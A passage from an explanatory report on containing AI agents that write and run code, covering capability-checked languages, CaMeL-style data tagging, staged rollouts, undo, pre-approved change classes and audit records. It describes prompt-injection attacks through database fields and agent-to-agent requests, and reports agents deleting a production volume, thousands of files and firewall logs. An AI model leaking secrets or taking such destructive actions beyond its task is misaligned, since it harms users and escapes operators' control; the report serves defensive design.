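4. When the code calls a supplied function, the request goes to a supervising program outside the isolate, which adds the access key and forwards the request to the MCP server.
5. The model gets back only what the code printed.

Varda and Pai were mainly interested in efficiency. They argue that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls because their training data contains far more real code. But the design also keeps access keys away from the agent. They write that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys", which is a little too strong because a badly designed tool could return a key in its result.

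Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a similar approach in which each tool is a file and the agent opens only the ones it needs. In one example, this reduced the text the model processed from 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 2,000. The code can also filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and print only five. The harness can replace personal details with placeholders before the model sees them, then restore the real values when the code sends them to another service. Anthropic warns that running such code requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls do not need.

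An isolated interpreter can still have a very broad interface. Carey's *Code Mode* describes a server that gives agents access to Cloudflare's entire API, with more than 2,500 operations, through two tools called `search` and `execute`. Their descriptions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for a separate tool per operation. The code has no access to files or the general internet, but it can send any request to the API. The permissions that the user selects when connecting the agent limit what those requests can do.

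Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns that "Code execution does not replace authorization" and tells developers to enforce permissions and approvals inside each function, before it changes anything. This matters more now that code mode is on by default in Cloudflare's MCP server portals, which give agents access to several MCP servers at one address (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, Cloudflare, 2026).

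### Rejecting a program before it runs

An interpreter blocks a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, and by then earlier lines may have changed something. A compiler can check the whole program before any of it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, in which agents write their code in Scala 3. An experimental feature of Scala 3 records which capabilities each piece of code uses. A capability is an ordinary value, such as a handle for a folder, and code without the handle can't open the folder's files.

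TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper. The agent's code can transform the contents, but only with a function that uses no capabilities. In outline:

```scala
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)          // accepted
secret.map(s => { out.write(s); s })    // rejected
```

The second function uses `out`, a file handle, so it could copy the secret to that file. The compiler rejects the program, and none of it runs. It also rejects code that would keep a folder handle longer than permitted, or that uses language features that could hide a capability from the check. Some limits apply only at runtime. For example, a path outside the permitted folder passes the compiler but causes an error when the program runs. If the agent prints a wrapped secret, the user sees the contents and the model receives asterisks.

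Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials per model with the wrapper and 131 without. In each set, 120 trials combined an ordinary task with a prompt injection, and in the other 11 the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, the agent's output never contained a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Most of MiniMax's leaks came when the user asked for the secrets, which it revealed in 8 of those 11 trials.

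Writing Scala hardly affected how well the agents performed. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of real software bugs, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, lets a running program ask a model to write a missing piece of its code. In the paper's example, an account holds 100, and the model writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns text where the program needs a number. A language that finds such errors only while running could subtract the 50 before it reaches the error. LACUNA's compiler rejects both lines before either runs, so the balance stays at 100, and the model gets the error message and tries again.

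The compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code on a benchmark of difficult research questions. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point loss is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls.

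Zhao and colleagues also note that code can pass every type check and still be wrong. In the account cleanup, for example, a strict compiler would make the agent decide how to handle an account with no login date, but the agent could satisfy the compiler by substituting the earliest possible date.

### CaMeL and its successors

TACIT's wrapper controls where secret data can go. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) also tracks where each piece of data came from (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). For example, if a user asks an agent to send Bob a message about a meeting and the agent gets Bob's address from a chat channel, CaMeL tracks that the address came from that channel.

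1. A planning model, which sees the request but not the channel, writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, send the message.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns an address.
3. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before the program sends the message, a policy checks the tags. If it requires a recipient from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses to send it.

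An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the post. The attacker may still get the second model to return a false address, which is why CaMeL needs the tags. The drawback is that the agent has to plan without looking at the data. In the account cleanup, nothing in the planning model's input would show that some accounts have no login date.

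Zhao and colleagues compared their own results for LACUNA with published results for CaMeL and TACIT on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted attacks. Each system faced 949 attacks with each of two models. Across both models, one attack succeeded against CaMeL, one against TACIT and eight against LACUNA. A LACUNA agent can still misuse any capability its task needs.

Later work has found gaps in CaMeL and extended it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that its tags can miss information that depends on a branch in the program. If the code changes a variable only when a secret value is "yes", an unchanged variable reveals that the value is "no". CaMeL doesn't tag the variable then, because the line that would have changed it never ran.

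CaMeL's policies check one call at a time while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan, including the order of the steps, before the first call. For example, one rule for a security team's agent requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a test, CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what kinds of rules CaMeLoT adds but doesn't estimate how often CaMeL fails.

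CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In a test from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), three agents, each protected by CaMeL, had to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled this text as data, but the second put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treats such requests as trusted, so it sent the email. The paper's fix is to send instructions and data separately. Across its benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fix also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

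### What reviewers would read

With a narrow interface, an organisation can determine the worst a script could do by reviewing the supplied functions rather than reading every script. These functions, like policy rules, stay the same from one task to the next, and because they are ordinary code, they can go through the usual release process.

However, each function needs a more careful review than a script that runs once, because the reviewer has to consider anything that a future script might pass to the function, including text from an attacker.

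Agents can also save their own programs as new tools, which someone would then have to review. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that makes this review easier. Each program declares the kinds of effect it uses, such as reading files or fetching web pages, and the compiler rejects any program that uses an effect it didn't declare. For example, if a tool that counts to-do comments declares only file reading, a reviewer knows without reading its code that it can't change a file. When the tool runs, it can't do anything its author wasn't already permitted to do.

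### The cost of a narrow interface

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent can do without a shell. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks.

| Harness | Tasks solved in at least one attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |

The reported conclusion is that the agent could do about two thirds of the work without a shell. If every attempt counts separately, successes fell from 34 to 18, which is closer to half. L3M may also have trailed Claude Code for other reasons, since nobody had yet tuned it for performance.

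An unrestricted shell would make the other limits almost pointless, as it did in the harnesses that restricted only their own file tools. Even one permitted command can allow a wide range of actions. For example, `pytest` runs the project's own code, so an agent that may edit the source and run the tests can run nearly any program it can write. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox as well. TACIT has the same problem because its guarantees don't cover outside programs that the agent's code starts.

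L3M deals with one case of this by letting an agent edit a Makefile but running the file only after a person has approved its exact contents and those of the scripts it calls. Any later edit cancels the approval. This would help with the `make clean` example if the person notices which folder the command deletes.

Someone also has to write the functions. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines, and each customer-service domain needed a few hundred more. That effort is reasonable for a job that agents do every day, but for a one-off cleanup, writing the functions could take longer than doing the job by hand.

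The interface may also lack something the task needs. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the initial prediction did not include permission to edit the source file. A user can grant the missing permission if the harness allows it, but after the third or fourth request many people would probably give the agent shell access.

**Harmful combinations.** Permitted calls can also do harm together. For instance, an agent that can both read a private project and publish files to an outside site could leak the project. Eisenach and colleagues suggest dividing such work between two agents. The first can read the project but has no network access, so it sends questions to the second, which can search the web but can't open the project. If the first agent sends only one message, with a fixed length of *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits of information about the project can leave, however much the second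 agent sends out. This limit assumes that the agents can't communicate in any other way, such as through the timing of messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on what passes between them.

### Credentials with narrow rights

An access token can work as a capability if the service that accepts it limits what the token permits. If the PocketOS agent's token had covered only web domains, the hosting company would have refused the deletion. The agent might then have searched for another token, but the search would have given the user more time to notice.

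The harness can also keep tokens where the agent can't read them. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a platform that stores a user's tokens in a vault and adds the right one to each connection. A vault alone wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the token was in an unrelated file. The company would also have had to find and remove old tokens its agents could read.

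Newer designs make permissions expire. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses signed capabilities that have a limited lifetime and budget and work only within one agent's session. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), a model proposes short-lived permissions for the current task, and ordinary code checks them before the agent can change anything. The PocketOS agent could not have used a token that had expired after the last domain change.

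### The account cleanup through a narrow interface

For the account cleanup, the company could run the agent's code in an isolated interpreter with two functions. `list_accounts` returns each account's number and last login date. `deactivate_accounts` marks accounts as inactive, which blocks logins but deletes nothing:

```python
def deactivate_accounts(ids):
    if len(ids) > 100:
        raise ValueError("at most 100 accounts per call")
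    for account_id in ids:
        set_status(account_id, "inactive", task=current_task())
```

The harness has to run this function in a separate process from the agent's code. Otherwise, that code could probably reach the database connection through the function.

The agent could then make the same mistake as before:

```python
old = [a.id for a in list_accounts()
       if (a.last_login or date.min) < cutoff]
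for i in range(0, len(old), 100):
    deactivate_accounts(old[i:i + 100])
```

This code selects the same 1,500 accounts and deactivates them in 15 calls. The limit of 100 applies to each call separately, so preventing this would require a limit on the whole task, as with the policy rule.

The 300 customers with no login date would be unable to sign in, but their data would remain. The function also records which task changed each account, so the company could find and reactivate them with one query instead of restoring them from a backup. The reviewer should check that deactivation has no permanent side effects, such as cancelling a subscription.

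A reviewer who knows the login system might also suggest that the function refuse accounts with no login date. That would prevent this mistake in every later script, but only if the function looks up the date itself.

The narrow interface also protects against a customer who hides an instruction in the notes field. `list_accounts` doesn't return notes, so the agent never reads the instruction, and the code has no function for sending data to an outside address.

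The employee asked for the accounts to be deleted, and deactivating them doesn't finish that job. The company could delete inactive accounts later with an ordinary, reviewed program that the agent can't call.

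## Staged rollout and undo for an agent's actions

Deactivating accounts instead of deleting them gives the company time to notice a mistake. Software teams also gain time by releasing a new version to a few users first. A staged rollout can limit the damage from an agent's actions too, but only if the agent repeats the same action on many targets and someone can tell soon enough that it went wrong.

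### How a canary exposes a bad release

A small canary limits how many users a fault affects, but it also makes the fault harder to detect in the overall error rate. If the new version fails on 20% of its requests but raises the overall error rate to only 1%, the increase may look like ordinary noise. Google therefore measures the canary and the control separately before it widens a release. In this example, their error rates would be 20% and close to zero.

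The canary also has to run long enough to receive a representative mix of requests, and some faults appear only at busy hours. Its metrics have to be measured over a period no longer than the canary itself. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the team judges it by errors per hour, it can fail because of something that happened before it started. Comparing the whole service before and after a release is riskier than comparing two groups at the same time, because customers may behave differently at the weekend.

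Chamley, a solutions architect at Google Cloud, reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Code that an agent writes for release can go through the same process. LaunchDarkly's *Ship AI-built code with AgentControl or CodeControl* recommends putting each AI-generated change behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off without a new release. The rollout starts at 5% to 10% of traffic and reverts automatically if a chosen metric crosses its threshold.

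### What a single deletion lacks

The PocketOS agent deleted one volume with one request, so a staged rollout could not have tried the deletion on a small share of targets first or compared them with a control group. A single payment has the same problem.

A bulk deletion has many targets, but the usual error signals may not reveal a mistake. A database returns success even when the program deletes the wrong account, so the account cleanup would have an error rate of zero either way. The first sign of a mistake might be a customer who can't sign in, perhaps weeks later.

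### The account cleanup in batches

Suppose the harness splits the 1,500 selected accounts into batches and starts with 50 chosen at random. One account in five is wrong, so the chance that the batch contains no wrong account is about

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014,

or 1 in 70,000. (The exact chance is slightly lower because the harness can't pick the same account twice.) On average, the batch contains ten of the 300 customers with no login date.

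The order matters a great deal:

| How the harness picks the first 50 | Wrong accounts among them |
| --- | --- |
| At random | About 10 |
| Oldest login first, using the script's dates | 50 |
| Oldest login first, sorted by PostgreSQL | 0 |

The script replaces each empty date with the earliest possible date, so its sort puts all 300 wrong accounts first. If PostgreSQL did the sorting in ascending order, it would put empty dates last by default, so the first 24 batches would be correct and hide the mistake. Sorting by account number could also hide it if the empty dates all came from one old import.

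A small random batch is much less reliable at catching rare mistakes. If only 15 of the 1,500 accounts were wrong, a batch of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The harness would need a batch of about 270 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

A wrong account in the first batch reveals the mistake only if someone notices it. An employee could check each of the 50 customers for recent orders, or the harness could run a query to do it. Otherwise the company has to wait for customers to notice. Suppose the first batch deactivates ten active customers, each with a 1 in 30 chance of trying to sign in on a given day. The chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (29/30)¹⁰, or 29%, within a day and 91% within a week. A week's pause would probably reveal the mistake, provided that someone monitors failed sign-ins to deactivated accounts. If the agent runs all the batches without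 pausing, it will finish before anyone has complained.

After a clean first batch, the company could deactivate 200 more accounts, pause again, and then do the remaining 1,250. The harness has to enforce the pauses, because an agent working to finish the job may not pause on its own.

### Rate limits and delays

A rate limit gives people time to react to a fast agent. The Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would have needed 80 minutes at ten files a second. A user who took five seconds to stop it would have lost another 50 files instead of more than 2,000. A circuit breaker halts the agent when its activity passes a set threshold. Google requires both for agents that work on its production systems, according to *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues.

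Neither would have saved PocketOS's database, because one request was enough to delete it. A delay suits that case better, such as the 48 hours that Abdelwahab describes for deletions on Railway's website. The delay helps only if a person learns that a deletion is pending, so the notice should go to someone who will read it, not just to the agent's session. The agent also shouldn't have permission to shorten the delay.

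### Autonomy that grows with a record

An organisation can also give an agent more independence in stages, letting it act alone in a test system first and in production later. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings for Azure SRE Agent, a site reliability engineering (SRE) tool that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. In Review mode the agent proposes a repair and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it makes the repair and reports it afterwards.

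Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode for test environments and Review mode for incidents in production. It advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve its repairs. But in Review mode the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so it can send an email without asking. New incident response plans default to Autonomous, even though the agent itself defaults to Review, so a team has to switch them to Review for production.

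A few weeks of approvals may be weaker evidence of an agent's safety than they seem. If one proposal in ten were harmful, the agent would still have a 4% chance of making 30 good ones in a row. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with similar confidence takes about 3,000 good proposals in a row. The approvals are also weak evidence if the approver was clicking without reading, and a good record of restarting servers is almost no evidence that the agent can safely delete customer accounts.

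Google defines five levels of autonomy, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the agent manages a whole incident alone. Its AI Operator agent needs an engineer's approval for each repair in critical operations (L2) but acts without approval on minor incidents (L3). Before promoting an agent, Google compares its proposals with answers that human experts have verified. A proposal to roll back a program counts as correct only if it names the right program and version.

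AI Operator can't change production directly. It sends each repair to a separate control system called Actus, which handles it in four steps:

1. Actus turns the request into a concrete plan that uses a tool from an approved list.
2. It performs a dry run, confirms that the repair addresses an open incident and checks for other actions under way.
3. If the risk looks unusually high, it downgrades an L3 request to L2 and asks an engineer.
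4. It carries out the repair and monitors whether it succeeded.

AI Operator then waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission across the company.

Incident repair suits this approach because the same repairs recur and the alert clears fairly quickly when a repair works. The account cleanup has no similar alert to show whether the agent deleted the right customers.

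### What the operators report

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often its repairs succeeded or caused harm. They report that incidents ended 10% sooner when engineers received a suggested cause, and about 44% sooner when they had automatically built investigation dashboards. People chose the repair in both cases, so these figures don't measure autonomous repair.

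AbdulAziz (2026) reports in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* that Microsoft's agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months and saved over 50,000 developer hours. Elsewhere Microsoft puts the saving at more than 20,000 hours every month, and the two figures are consistent only if most of the saving came recently. One team's average time to end an incident fell from 40.5 hours with people alone to 3 minutes. However, the agent may have handled simpler incidents, and AbdulAziz does not say how many repairs made things worse.

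*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, reports that DualLane, another operations agent, had 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year in production. The review cautions that every production report it found comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

### GoEX and checking after the act

A canary release depends on the operator being able to reverse a bad change. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed making reversal the main safeguard for agents. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than the code that produces it. Their harness lets the agent act first, shows the user what happened and offers an undo. Where no undo exists, it relies on "damage confinement", which limits in advance what the agent can reach.

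GoEX has two ways to undo a change:

- **Reversal** pairs each action with an opposite one, such as sending a Slack message and deleting it. The developer can supply the pair, or a model can write it.
- **Versioning** keeps the old state. For databases, GoEX holds the change in an open transaction until the user accepts it, and for files it uses the version control system Git.

Versioning gives stronger guarantees, but an open transaction can make other users wait. Reversal avoids the wait but depends on the undo being correct. GoEX can test a model's undo on a small mock database first. For web services, Patil and colleagues accept that a model may get a new undo wrong once. GoEX then records whether the undo worked.

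That single failure could do a lot of damage. The model writes the undo for a deletion from the original command and the database's schema, which describes the columns but not their contents. That undo couldn't restore the names and addresses of the 300 customers unless they had been saved beforehand. *GoEX* describes a design and a prototype but reports no measurements of how often undo works.

### Transactions around an agent's work

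Later systems automate the decision to undo. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that takes a snapshot of the files before any command that might change them, and restores it if the command ends with an error. Restoring the snapshot worked in all 20 trials with failed commands. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, a 39% increase, although the paper gives 14.5%. The sandbox keeps the changes if a command does the wrong thing without an error, so it would not undo `cleanup.py`, which finishes normally.

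*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses a better signal for cloud repairs. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and a score for how severe the fault is, and uses the score to decide whether to keep or undo a repair. On two benchmarks, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents, partly because it could undo a repair and try another.

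Cordon holds an agent's file changes and outgoing messages until the agent has finished, then checks the whole task before committing them. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 workflows in which an agent would otherwise have done something harmful, such as posting a summary that contained a secret. Cordon stopped all 45 in time. Checks modelled on existing defences, such as tool filters and output scanners, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. The workflows covered five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so it would probably catch a smaller share of harmful actions in ordinary use. On two benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

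Chen and colleagues also compared Cordon's rollback with Git commands that developers might use instead:

| Method | Differences left behind (median) | Work could resume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 trials |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

`git restore` left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. `git reset` and `git clean` removed most of those, but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

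### Restoring without erasing later work

An undo that comes hours later can erase changes other people made in the meantime. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file and then changed a different paragraph themselves, as a colleague might. In all four tests, restoring the saved copy erased the later change, while merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both changes affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

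In a database test, undoing the creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original wouldn't have revealed the loss. A safer undo restores a record only if it still has the value the agent gave it. So if the company reactivates the 300 customers, it should skip any account that an employee has since blocked for fraud.

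Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes:

| Class | Can someone undo it? | Example | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | Nothing to undo | Reading database rows | Act alone |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Saving a commit in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget |
| R3 | Only with difficulty or other people's help | Clearing Git's list of changes to commit | Ask each time |
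| R4 | No | A database command that changes data | Never act alone |

An exact undo requires a complete record of the earlier state, permission to restore it, and certainty that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Saving a copy first can move some R4 actions to R1. Deactivating customers' accounts would probably be R3, because that class includes changes to access.

Classifying tools takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the ratings matched, and 67 were higher. One R1 label was also too lenient, because undoing a Git commit during an unfinished merge lost the record of the merge.

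### Compensating actions

Many outside services can't restore an earlier state, but they may offer a second action that offsets the first. Database researchers developed this idea in the 1980s under the name "saga". *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks a long job into small steps, each with its own compensating operation. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't rent a car, the harness cancels the hotel and then the flight, though the traveller may still owe a cancellation fee.

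*Robust Agent Compensation* warns against having a model supply the details of each compensation, because the model may invent them. A wrong booking number could cancel somebody else's trip. The harness can prevent this by saving the number when the booking succeeds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes labeling each action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last kind. It adds that compensation gets harder when other agents have already acted on the result.

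A crash can also cause damage if the agent restarts and repeats a payment. Cordon attaches a unique key to each outgoing request to detect repeats, and it doesn't resend a request that may already have gone through. Few systems handle any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Soft deletion, separate backups and what nobody can recall

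Soft deletion marks data as deleted and hides it until a later process removes it for good. It protects only against deletions that go through it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data from inside a running database asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the cases were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's own system, which has a safeguard. A faulty `cleanup.py` would also delete from inside the database, so a 48-hour delay on deleting volumes wouldn't save the 300 accounts.

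Restoring those accounts would take a backup from before the deletion. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a feature that restores a production database to an earlier point in time, up to seven days back on one Replit plan. If a customer first complained on the tenth day, seven days of history would not go back far enough. The backup should also be stored where the agent can't delete it with its credentials, unlike the backups that PocketOS lost access to along with its volume.

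A backup can't undo the disclosure of information to someone outside the company. An agent can delete a public message, but the people who read it still know what it said. Sending messages in batches still helps, because it limits how many people receive a mistake. If an agent is emailing 1,500 customers and the text contains another customer's address, sending to 50 first can limit the exposure to those 50.

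## Pre-approved changes, version control and audit records

If a company has tested how to reactivate an account, it can decide in advance who may deactivate one. Formal change management already has a category for such routine changes, and that category can cover runtime code with some adjustment.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many organisations sort changes according to ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services. ServiceNow's *Change types* lists ITIL's three categories. A standard change is low-risk and common, with repeatable steps and a history of success. It needs no new approval each time because, as Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* explains, the organisation has already assessed the procedure. A normal change goes through the full process, and Metro State University's *Change Enablement* says the assessment should be proportional to the risk.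 An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to end a major outage.

Incident rates differ between categories of change. According to Out-Law News, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority studied a sample of financial firms and found that 1.6% of their technology changes in 2019 led to an incident. The rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency changes, perhaps because firms were more careful in an emergency.

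An agent's script doesn't qualify as a standard change, because the agent writes new code each time and that code has no track record. Treating `cleanup.py` as an emergency change would be worse, since old accounts aren't urgent and a review after the deletion comes too late. But every cleanup has the same effect, which is to change the status of old accounts in the same table. The company can approve that effect once and let the agent write whatever code produces it, as long as something outside the agent enforces the limits.

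### A pre-approved class for the account cleanup

The team that runs the customer database might write this invented class:

```text
Class:      deactivate-old-accounts, version 3
Owner:      customer database team
Trigger:    a request from someone in the accounts department
Scope:      set status to "inactive" in the production accounts table
Accounts:   login date on record, more than three years ago
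Limit:      2,000 accounts a week, across all tasks
Dry run:    required, at most one hour before each batch
Rollout:    50 accounts at random, a week's pause, then the rest
Undo:       reactivate by task number (the owner tests this quarterly)
Otherwise:  stop and send the request to the owner
Expires:    after six months, or when the login system changes
```

Suppose the employee asks for a cleanup and the agent makes its usual mistake. The harness can catch the mistake and finish the cleanup without anyone having to read the code. The dry run selects 1,500 accounts, and the harness looks each one up in the database and finds that 300 fall outside the class because they have no login date. It stops the run and sends the request to the database team, who know what an empty date means and tell the agent to leave those accounts alone. The corrected script selects 1,200 accounts. The harness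 deactivates 50 of them, waits a week, repeats the dry run and deactivates whichever of the other 1,150 still qualify.

Stopping is safer than having the harness go ahead with the 1,200 at once, because a script that wrongly selects 300 accounts may have other faults.

The class catches this mistake because its author required a login date. A general rule that sends a record to review if any field the class depends on is empty would also have caught it, even if the author hadn't thought of empty dates.

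The weekly limit covers all tasks together, because an agent could get around a per-task limit by starting a second task. The class excludes deletion, which is left to the ordinary, reviewed program that later removes inactive accounts.

The agent shouldn't decide whether its own action belongs to a pre-approved class. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, leaves it to the system's designers or operators to decide when a person must approve an action. It also warns against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow". The company can therefore approve a class once, but the harness has to check on every run that the action is within the class's limits.

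NIST's catalogue of controls similarly lets an organisation authorise internal connections for a class of devices, such as printers with a specified configuration, instead of for each device. Unlike printers with the same configuration, though, two scripts written for the same request may behave differently.

The right width for a class is hard to judge. A class that covered "any change to the accounts table" would be as loose as the `python:*` rules that many users write. If classes are too narrow, nearly everything goes to review, and AWS warns that teams bypass a heavy process when a change is urgent, which leaves no proper record. The owner can check how often reviewers changed requests that fell outside the class. If they approved the last 40 of one kind without a correction, and the results were good, that kind may justify its own class.

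### What stays the same between tasks

The agent writes new scripts each time, but the things that shape them rarely change, and when they do, people can review the changes in the usual way.

| Part of the configuration | How a change could affect the cleanup |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | The new model may handle an empty date differently |
| Standing instructions | "Process every record" could lead the agent to include accounts with no date |
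| Tool definitions | If `list_accounts` also returns the date an account was opened, the agent may use that date when the login date is empty |
| Policies and action classes | A limit of 20,000 accounts instead of 2,000 exposes half the table |
| Permission settings | A new allow rule may let a script run without a dry run |

None of these changes touches `cleanup.py`, because it doesn't exist until the agent writes it. Even the wording of tool descriptions can affect what an agent does. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommends a standard, neutral format for them.

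The company can put all five parts under version control and give each combination a release number. Each release should name an exact model version. If it names only a model family, the supplier may switch to a newer model, which will change the agent's behaviour even though the company's files haven't changed. NIST asks organisations to keep a formally reviewed baseline configuration and, as an optional addition, to retain earlier versions so that they can roll back. It also asks them to document and approve any deviation from the established settings. A user's private allow rule seems to be such a deviation.

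Testing a release takes more runs than testing ordinary code, because the agent may write a good script on one run and a faulty one on the next. Suppose the company has a test database and knows which 1,200 accounts a script should select from it. Release 41 selects the wrong accounts in 2 of 20 runs and release 42 in 5 of 20. A difference this large could easily be chance. If the true error rates were 10% and 25%, the company would need about 100 runs of each release for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

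A release that passes can go first to a few low-stakes tasks. The company can also test new limits against past actions before enforcing them, as with policy rules. If release 42 does badly, restoring release 41 brings back the old configuration, but the changes release 42 made to accounts must be undone separately.

An agent's instructions can also become outdated without anyone editing them, for example if the company decides to keep accounts for five years instead of three. AWS recommends a periodic review, for example every quarter, and a notice to the agent's owner whenever a business process changes.

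### The record of one action

Months later, an auditor may ask why a particular customer's account was inactive. This is an invented record of the first batch:

```text
Task:       7731, requested by employee 118 at 10:02
Request:    "deactivate the accounts nobody has used for three years"
Agent:      account-helper, release 41
Code:       cleanup.py, full text and hash saved
Ran in:     isolated interpreter, image 12, on the production database
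Dry run:    10:06, 1,200 accounts selected, all with a login date
Decision:   allowed at 10:07 by deactivate-old-accounts, version 3
Effects:    50 accounts changed from "active" to "inactive" (list saved)
Undo:       reactivate by task number 7731
```

The full text of the script matters because the agent may have overwritten or deleted the file by the time anyone looks. The release number can be used to look up the model, instructions, tools, rules and settings in force that morning. The image number identifies the interpreter and its installed packages.

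The record needs to include the basis for the decision, because an auditor could learn little from "allowed" alone. Here, the basis is the version of the class and the dry run that the decision relied on. If a person approved the action, the harness should save the prompt they saw, since someone who saw only `python cleanup.py` approved much less than someone who saw the list of accounts. The list of effects should come from the database, not from the agent's own summary.

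The company should also keep denied requests and the agent's earlier queries with their results. In the first attempt, a query might have shown that 300 accounts had no login date, and an auditor would want to know whether the agent saw that result. But the Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' logs grow large and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find. One solution is to keep a short record like this for every action that changes something, with the longer material linked to it.

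The agent needs its own identity, or the log will show only that employee 118 changed 50 accounts. Even then, an attack can look legitimate in the log. In one scenario from the same guidance, an attacker takes over a tool that a purchasing agent uses and approves payments with the agent's excessive permissions. The log looks normal because a trusted agent made each payment. Recording the request and the basis for the decision would make this easier to detect than listing only the actions.

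In another scenario, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

### What a replay can reproduce

An auditor can run the code again using the saved script, interpreter and data. `cleanup.py` should select the same 1,200 accounts when run on a copy of the table as it stood at 10:06, with the clock set to that time. If the script had called an outside service, the auditor would also need the service's original replies. The replay must run on an isolated copy, or it would change the accounts again.

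Running the agent again is much less reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate says identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in its context and changes in the environment. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model. Even if the agent writes a correct script on the second attempt, the first one may have been wrong. The harness therefore has to save the model's output at the time it is produced.

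Repeated runs can still help estimate how common a mistake is. If the agent substitutes the earliest date in 6 of 50 new runs, the underlying rate is probably between 5% and 24%. The company could then tell whether the mistake was a rare accident or a regular fault in release 41.

### What NIST's catalogue requires

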